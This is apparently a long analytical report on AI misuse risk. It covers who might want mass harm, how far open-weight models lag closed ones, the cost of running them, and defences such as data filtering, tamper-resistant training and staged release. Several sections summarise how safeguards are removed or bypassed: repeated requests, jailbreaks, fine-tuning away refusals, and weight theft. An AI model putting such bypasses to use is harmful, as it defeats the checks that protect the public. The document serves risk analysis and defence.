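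Nobody knows for certain what the maker wanted, but mischief or curiosity is by far the most likely explanation. Someone who seriously planned to kill everyone probably wouldn't have put the attempt on YouTube, or run it on a model that OpenAI could cut off at any time. The episode is therefore poor evidence that people want to end humanity, but it does suggest that somebody will soon choose terrible goals for an agent once a tool lets people set them.

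If an AI agent were capable enough to achieve a harmful goal, it would matter much less whether the person who set the goal was joking. But most people who would give such a goal to an agent too weak to achieve it would surely not give it to one that might succeed. The remaining danger is from people who misjudge what their agent can do, and from the few who wouldn't care.

### People who want everyone dead

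To separate a real wish for extinction from ordinary violence, Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had access to one. Anyone who pressed it knowingly would have to want both to die and to kill everyone else. That excludes most states and political terrorists, and even most suicide bombers, who die so that their group can survive.

*Agential Risks* lists five types of agent that might nevertheless cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

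- superintelligent machines;
- "idiosyncratic actors" with private motives, such as Heemeyer or the Columbine killers;
- ecoterrorists;
- religious terrorists, especially those who expect an apocalypse;
- rogue states.

Not all of them pass the button test. Torres counts a permanent and severe decline in the quality of life as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, and lists rogue states because one might impose a lasting world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would be an agent with its own goals, so any harm it caused would be misalignment rather than misuse, unless someone had deliberately given it harmful goals. A few months later, in *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres left out rogue states and added negative utilitarians, who believe that morality consists in minimizing suffering.

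Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts the same people by what they are trying to achieve: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. This helps because people with the same motive can have different aims. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society but did not want extinction. James Lee, another radical environmentalist, wanted people to stop having children. In September 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington, armed with a gun and explosives, and demanded programmes about reversing civilisation. Police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone on Earth.

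Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could plausibly lead a whole group to want to destroy humanity. Believers in "cathartic utopianism" think the corrupt world has to be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. The second ideology is extreme environmentalism, whose followers may think that other species can flourish only without humans. RISE, an American group of the early 1970s, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view seems to support a "benevolent world-exploder", who ends all suffering by ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

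They are more confident that some individuals want to exterminate humanity. Among eight billion people, some of them severely depressed, delusional or full of hatred, they consider it almost certain that at least a handful do. But they think one person would find it much harder than a group would, and a group's members would have to agree to it. People join extremist movements because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement. None of these would normally make someone accept the death of everybody, since that would include the relative or lover.

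This is a good reason to expect few omnicidal groups, but it assumes that an attacker needs colleagues. Shah and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need, and Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves list AI among the advances that could considerably lower the barriers. If a capable model could do the work of several specialists, the number of potential attackers would be closer to the "handful" of individuals than to the much smaller number of groups.

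Their paper describes three ways in which terrorists could bring about extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They could attack directly, for example with an engineered disease, a superintelligent AI, or a deception that starts a nuclear war. They could also sabotage protections against another danger, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid or the safeguards around a superintelligent system. This would take less skill, and the saboteurs might not want anyone to die. Finally, an ordinary attack could provoke governments into doing something disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, a state hunting terrorists hastily removes the safeguards from a superintelligent system, which then becomes a threat.

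Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that all this is possible but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. An attack would require expertise and resources far beyond those of even a state-sponsored terrorist group, and sabotage and overreaction would lead to extinction only in unusual circumstances. They give ratings in words, not probabilities. They wrote in 2023, when publicly available AI systems were much weaker, so their judgement about capability may become outdated sooner than their analysis of motives.

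*Who shapes global risk* (2026) points out that very few groups usually have the power to influence a global catastrophe. The author's neighbours, for example, have no say in whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. Torres has moved some way towards this view, and now wants to combine the study of omnicidal people with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", those who would be most responsible if a catastrophe had happened. For AI, how much weight omnicidal individuals deserve depends on whether only a few companies and states continue to have the most dangerous systems.

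### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Writers on this subject nearly always mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, because it combined an apocalyptic faith with a serious effort to get weapons of mass destruction. The philosopher Toby Ord counts Aum as a group that sought human extinction, but another philosopher, David Thorstad, denies that it did.

Aum began as a religious organisation. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, he came to believe that Aum must bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After the group failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, it turned to violence. The weapons it sought included a device to cause earthquakes.

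Torres describes the apocalypse Aum expected as a third world war, with consequences "unparalleled in human history". Aum taught that people with great karma and those under the group's protection would survive it. So Asahara seems to have wanted a catastrophe that left survivors for him to lead. The title of Robert Jay Lifton's history of the group, *Destroying the World to Save It*, fits this reading. On this evidence, Thorstad is right that Aum did not seek extinction.

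Part of the disagreement may only be about definitions. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat Aum as a case of "existential terrorism", but their term includes attempts to cause a global collapse of civilisation, which Aum clearly fits. The subway attack itself probably had a much smaller purpose. The usual account is that the cult's leaders hoped to disrupt an imminent police raid.

Aum therefore shows that an organised group with scientists and money may try to kill on an enormous scale, though not that such a group would want to kill everyone. The difference matters less in practice than it seems, because people who trust karma to protect them are unlikely to check whether their weapon would leave survivors.

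Other cults have been suicidal without wanting to kill everyone else. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing they would board an alien spacecraft behind a comet. The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in Uganda, killed 778 people after a failed prophecy caused unrest among its members. Torres knows of no notable group that has been both suicidal and omnicidal, but thinks the elements needed for one already exist.

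### How common the wish is

Surveys have found a surprising amount of sympathy for destruction. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study a trait they call "need for chaos". Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* describes their surveys of 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark. They asked whether people "get a kick" out of natural disasters in foreign countries, and whether, when thinking about political and social institutions, people couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn". About 40% did not disagree with the statement about institutions.

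That figure overstates the case, since "did not disagree" includes people with no opinion, and the question is about institutions, not the people in them. Stricter measures give lower numbers. In a University of Delaware survey of 1,600 people, described by Brewminate, fewer than 15% tended to score high on need for chaos. According to Outside the Beltway's *Burn it All Down*, only about 5% belong to the group that purely wants to burn everything down. Even among the roughly 20% drawn to overthrowing the system, the researchers quoted by PsyPost (2022) found that a considerable share wanted to rebuild institutions without violence.

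Yet 5% of American adults is around 13 million people, and if anything like that number were ready to kill strangers, there would be far more killings. The trait is still related to behaviour, since high scorers are more supportive of political violence and more willing to knowingly share false information. But Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux argue that these people hope to gain status as the old order collapses. Status requires other people, so even the most sincere of them would have little reason to want human extinction.

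Personality traits are no better for estimating the number of potential attackers. By strict clinical criteria, about 1% of adults are psychopaths, which would be tens of millions of people worldwide, but most of them never kill anyone.

The number of people who have actually attacked strangers is far smaller. The Violence Project, an American research group, has recorded roughly 200 people who have shot and killed four or more other people in a public place in the United States since 1966. That is about three a year, or one for every 80 million or so residents. Over fifty years of adult life, that is about one person in 1.6 million.

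This is close to Bostrom's guess of one in a million. The count leaves out people who used other weapons, as well as those who failed or never tried, and it covers only the United States, which has far more such shootings than other rich countries. Many of the killers expected to die, so no punishment would have deterred them. Most of the killers were angry at a workplace, a school or a particular group of people, so the share of people who would kill millions must be lower, and the share who want nobody to survive lower still. There are too few known cases to estimate either share.

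The value of p probably varies by a factor of many thousands across the motives. Fraud and mischief are so common that anyone releasing a capable AI system should assume people will use it for both. For mass killing, one in a million is a defensible guess, though perhaps a high one.

### From a wish to an act

Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a group and two individuals who openly favored human deaths on a mass scale. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto called humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer" to be expunged from the planet. In 1989, a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. The paper records no attempt by any of the three to act on these views.

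Writing a manifesto takes little effort and brings attention, whereas an attack takes months of work, during which the plotter may lose interest, recover from a depression or confide in someone who calls the police. Some people also only mean to provoke. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement sincerely believes that the Earth would be better off without people, but rejects violence and coercion. Linkola's button, like Torres's, only shows what someone says they would do if killing took no effort, and nearly every real mass killing takes a great deal.

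Someone who intends an attack has good reasons to keep quiet about it, so the absence of a manifesto is not reassuring.

How people use the means they already have is better evidence. More than a billion people can drive, and driving into a crowd takes no special skill. Petrol and knives are available almost everywhere. Attacks with all of these happen, but very few of the people who could carry one out ever do. Something other than a lack of weapons must have stopped nearly everyone who has ever felt like killing strangers, whether it was conscience, fear, attachment to particular people, or the mood passing.

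This is a strong argument against expecting a wave of attacks as soon as AI makes some weapon easier to get, but a weaker one against the possibility of a single very large attack. A car is of little use to someone who wants to kill thousands, and both the Columbine killers and Aum tried to kill far more people than they did. Torres argues that lone attackers have done limited damage because their means were limited. If that is right, some people who do not attack with cars would use a more powerful weapon, and there is no way to count them in advance.

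AI could also reduce the effort involved. If an agent did most of the planning and dull work, choosing to cause harm would be more like pressing the button, and statements such as Linkola's would deserve to be taken more seriously.

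## What it takes to get and alter a capable model

An AI agent can take most of the effort out of an attack only if the attacker can get a capable model that does not refuse. The most capable models are closed, so the capability available to a malicious person depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

### Finding a capable model

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Earlier releases had much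 the same lag, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 130. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that the top open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including attacks on simulated company networks. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models from early and mid-2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported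 that by December the gap was broadly unchanged, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, also Chinese, matching Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks.

These figures depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on those with private questions, but only four to six months on those with public ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for the models it covers. Open-weight models don't always lag more in hacking than in other areas. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 in hacking.

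Suppose some harmful task needs a fixed level of ability that closed models reach in January. With a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight model will reach it between April and August. Keeping closed models away from malicious people therefore delays those people by a few months, unless open-weight developers also hold back. The delay may be longer than these figures if companies keep their strongest models private for a while, because Raschka's method can't account for unreleased models.

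AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used it this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. Four months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but not to replace every old system in a hospital. It is much too short to build up defences against a new disease.

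### Running it

Running an open-weight model takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold all the weights at once. To save space, people often store each weight in only 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate. For a model with a trillion weights:

1 trillion weights × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits = 500 billion bytes = 500 gigabytes

The computer also needs working memory for the text the model is reading and writing. A top-end gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory.

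| Model | Number of weights | Gigabytes at 4 bits each | 32-gigabyte cards needed, before working memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 35 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 320 billion | 160 | 5 |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 | 44 |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers Llama 2 70B the first open model that approached the frontier. An enthusiast could run it at home. Kimi K3 is forty times larger, based on the size reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). The model's mixture-of-experts design saves computation by using only some of the weights for each word, but the computer still has to hold all of them.

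Someone without such a machine can rent one. Eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would just about hold Kimi K3. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, the set would cost $32 an hour, or about $770 a day. That would put off most people who are merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to make money.

Paying a company that already runs the model is usually cheaper than running it oneself. These companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's own prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens against a simulated network would cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,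 another Chinese open-weight model, although the cheapest model also got less far.

The company running the model can see an attacker's requests and could block them, but in practice it may not notice. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 build attacks on six new versions of the Firefox browser. They told the model that this was a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and no provider's safeguards reacted. Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early tests. They also spent about $100,000 on computing for Google's Chrome without producing a working attack.

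A rented machine gives more privacy, since the owner doesn't normally inspect what a customer runs on it, but it leaves a record of payment. Only people with their own hardware avoid both the risk of inspection and the payment record, and most of them are limited to smaller models. Smaller models are improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. Lawfare, an online publication on security and law, argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro already performs at that level in AISI's tests, but it needs data-centre hardware. If the 2025 trend continues, a desktop equivalent could follow in 2027.

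### Making it comply

Some open-weight models hardly need altering. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

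Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

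Anthropic's staff tested GLM-5.3 in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the counts. Starting from known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while two models from earlier in the year scored zero.

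Failing seven times in eight matters less for a program than for a human hacker, because the program can easily try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one exploit about 73% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that fails on a difficult flaw will tend to fail on it again.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards from the weights cost about $1,200 and that the altered model then complied fully.

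Anthropic has an interest in this contrast because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox support that finding. Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen included in their report on the launch in August, are more mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

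*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in early October that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on a private machine.

The $1,200 price overstates the barrier for most people, because only one person has to pay it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on what others have published, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. Once a team alters a model and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it without knowing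 how the team altered it.

The argument from large numbers is especially strong for altering a model. Suppose 10,000 people are able to alter a new model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so and publishing the result. The expected number of altered copies is ten, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. These people may dislike censorship, enjoy the challenge or want a model that writes violent fiction, without wanting to cause harm. This step therefore doesn't require one person to have both skill and murderous intent, a combination whose rarity reassures Amodei.

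Altered models are plentiful. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that there were over 6,500 in July in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, published on 11 November 2026. It also reported the view that most people who use altered models mean no harm. That is very plausible, since ordinary models sometimes refuse reasonable requests from novelists, doctors and security staff. But altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

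For an open-weight model, then, P(compliance) in the formula for serious harm is close to 1 for anyone who can find an altered copy and run it. Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors pose most of the danger from the largest models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes such models. They are probably right about altering the largest models or running them in private, but their point is weaker for people who only want to use one, because hosted models are cheap.

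### Keeping it capable and available

A model that never refuses may still be unable to help an attacker. Careless alteration can weaken its general reasoning, and an attacker who can't judge its answers may not notice. The developer may also have weakened a dangerous ability before release. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working exploits. Removing refusals doesn't restore such an ability. That requires retraining the model on suitable material, which takes more skill and computing power. The reduction seems to have been partial, since AISI still found the model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks.

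People gain more by removing the safeguards from larger models, which are also the hardest to run. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size.

How long an altered copy stays useful depends on the harm. A copy used for hacking soon becomes outdated, because defenders with newer models find and fix the flaws it could have exploited. But a copy that could help someone do harm with poisons or diseases today could help just as much in ten years, because knowledge about these doesn't go out of date in the same way. By then, ordinary computers will probably be able to run it.

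Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find by removing them. Hugging Face removed Kilcher's racist chatbot in 2022, but Transformer found that it removed altered models inconsistently. The label "uncensored" covers both writing aids and models tuned for crime, so removing every model with that label would mostly affect harmless users. Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove during training.

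### What keeps people out of closed models

The provider of a closed model can check customers' identities, monitor their requests and ban their accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use the models with the most hacking ability. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. A criminal who wants Mythos 5 would have to join one of those organisations, deceive Anthropic or steal an approved customer's login.

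Monitoring also makes failed attempts riskier for attackers. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. Someone with a downloaded model can try as often as they like in private. On a closed model, each try may alert the provider, which can ban the attacker before one succeeds. The banned person can open another account, but identity checks make that slower and riskier. Layers of protection also help. If a harmful request has to get past the model's training, a filter and a later review of the account, and each misses one such request in ten, only one in 1,000 gets through. That assumes the layers fail independently, but a cleverly disguised request may well get past all three.

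Tse and colleagues note that a provider sees only a narrow part of what customers do with a model's answers. A plot may look like ordinary programming, or the plotter may spread it over several accounts and companies. Customers can also sometimes alter a closed model, because some providers let them fine-tune it without seeing its weights, and this can override the safety training. The provider keeps the altered copy on its own computers, however, and can inspect or delete it.

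All of these protections depend on the weights staying secret. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on 4chan. Companies guard their leading models far more closely now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their protections, including security, after tests couldn't rule out that new models could help people make biological weapons.

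A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them. At one gigabit per second, which many home connections now reach, copying 500 gigabytes takes about 67 minutes, so companies have to watch for large transfers as well as intruders. An employee with access could be as dangerous as an outside hacker. The most likely thief is probably a state, since it would have the skill to break in and the computers to run the model. A state would also have good reason to keep the weights to itself, in which case few others would gain anything. If a thief published them instead, anyone could alter a leading model straight away, and defenders would lose the months they normally have to prepare.

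## How developers try to make released models resist misuse

A provider's filters and monitoring are separate from the weights, so people who download a model can run it without them. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing filters with the weights, because filters prevent some accidents and deter unskilled attackers, though they won't stop determined ones. Once the weights are public, lasting protection has to come from what the weights contain. A developer that hasn't yet published the weights can also release them in stages or withhold them.

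### Refusing and never having learned

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that such training is often a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. To undo it, an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour, and a small number of examples is usually enough. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge this way could plausibly work only where people reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

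If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to find suitable texts, judge which of them are right, and train the model on them for long enough to learn the subject. Enough of the right training can still teach a model almost any subject. Stephen Casper, who co-led experiments on models that hadn't learned such material, therefore slightly overstated their resistance when he told the University of Oxford (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

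### Filtering the training data

In those experiments, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. To measure this safely, they used a public set of related but fairly harmless biology questions.

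A simple program first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and passed those that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the text. A small language model could then read the rest, keeping harmless text such as advice to cover your cough and removing instructions for creating a pathogen. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped every flagged document in the main stage of training. They used the second check only in the weaker of their two filters, on the last part of the data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

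The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On a version of the biology test that didn't show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 rounds of adjusting the weights. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those added defences, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biology.

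In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack on this scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands, but they think the real obstacle is finding good material to train on. The biology texts in their attack came from a collection that, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Nobody has yet measured how good the material has to be.

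The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models passages containing the answers, the models answered well. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's internal signals on forbidden topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. An attacker still has to find the right passages, which is part of the work. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think models with expert knowledge may likewise search better than those without it, but they know of no direct test on large models.

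Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. It has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive text, probably because that takes no precise knowledge. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its models' weights, suggests that much of biology rests on specific experimental findings, which a model picks up from particular documents and can't easily infer. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, and attack and defence use overlapping skills. Filtering therefore seems least useful for hacking, where open-weight models are already close to the best closed ones.

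Results from other models are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction. Halving the training data on a subject is much weaker than removing it, so this result is little evidence about thorough filtering. Scale, an AI data company, reports that it and its research partners found recoverable harmful knowledge in an open-weight biology model whose developers had filtered the data.

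*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document. In models with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much training text after token filtering as after "unlearning", in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. After filtering whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, but larger models also needed less text to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing used to train them. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so how long a filter would resist retraining in a leading model is largely a guess.

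### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack stops working. Unlearning methods are meant to make the dangerous knowledge unusable.

These defences have a poor record. Casper and colleagues report that, when other researchers test them, even the best fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and many fail after a few dozen. Each defence prepares the model for a narrow range of alterations, and other kinds often succeed. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, a serious drawback for a company that wants people to use it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it.

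Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might work better during pre-training, before the knowledge is well established. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried something similar in *DETER*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical text and, throughout pre-training, repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting it. With a one-billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of a model trained on unfiltered data as they would have needed after filtering alone. This is the most encouraging recent result for tamper resistance, but the model is tiny by current standards.

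### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Since attackers can usually remove safeguards, a developer needs to know before release what the model could do without them. Earlier developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about an altered copy. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers then made the most dangerous version they could.

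The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first used OpenAI's own training tools to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it lost little general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. OpenAI also tracks a third severe risk, AI that improves itself, but the researchers thought fine-tuning was unlikely to make much difference to it.

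They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model at the time. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open-weight model was already at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

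The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and the extra training barely helped. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management or stopping too soon. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025. Their comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because they did not give those models the same hostile training. However, a real attacker might have better data or tools, or might teach the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

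METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. But OpenAI did not publish which test results would have put gpt-oss in the "High" category. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was mostly behind o3, but without the thresholds they can't tell how close either model was to "High".

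### Releases since gpt-oss

The comparison with o3 soon became outdated. In 2025, every model in OpenAI's study failed the simulated network attacks without hints. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are now far better at such attacks, so someone looking for an open-weight model for hacking has little reason to choose gpt-oss.

This exposes a problem with judging a release by how much risk it adds beyond existing models. Each new model raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small, acceptable increases can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. If each release were 5% more dangerous than the last, for example, the danger would double after about 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and said that developers should also consider the total risk.

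Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues examined the reports for ten of the most downloaded models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only the one for gpt-oss covered tests of hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them.

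Thinking Machines later ran a similar test on Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, before publishing those weights in July 2026. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no uplift beyond what other open-weight models already gave. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company doesn't report taking OpenAI's further step of training the model to be better at biology or hacking, so its test may have been less demanding. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, noted that the model's safety documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

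The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case fine-tuning tests and giving auditors full access to the model, but developers still mostly choose their own tests. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order also called for classified tests of models' hacking ability, whose results the public presumably won't see.

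### Staged and withheld release

A developer who is unsure about a model can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group of users on the company's computers, then letting vetted defenders fine-tune the model there and vetted researchers study its weights. The public would then get monitored access before any release of the weights. The company can stop at any stage if it finds a problem, and defenders can use the time to repair their systems. But people may behave well while the company is monitoring them, and nobody can reverse the release of the weights.

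Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even from altered copies.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

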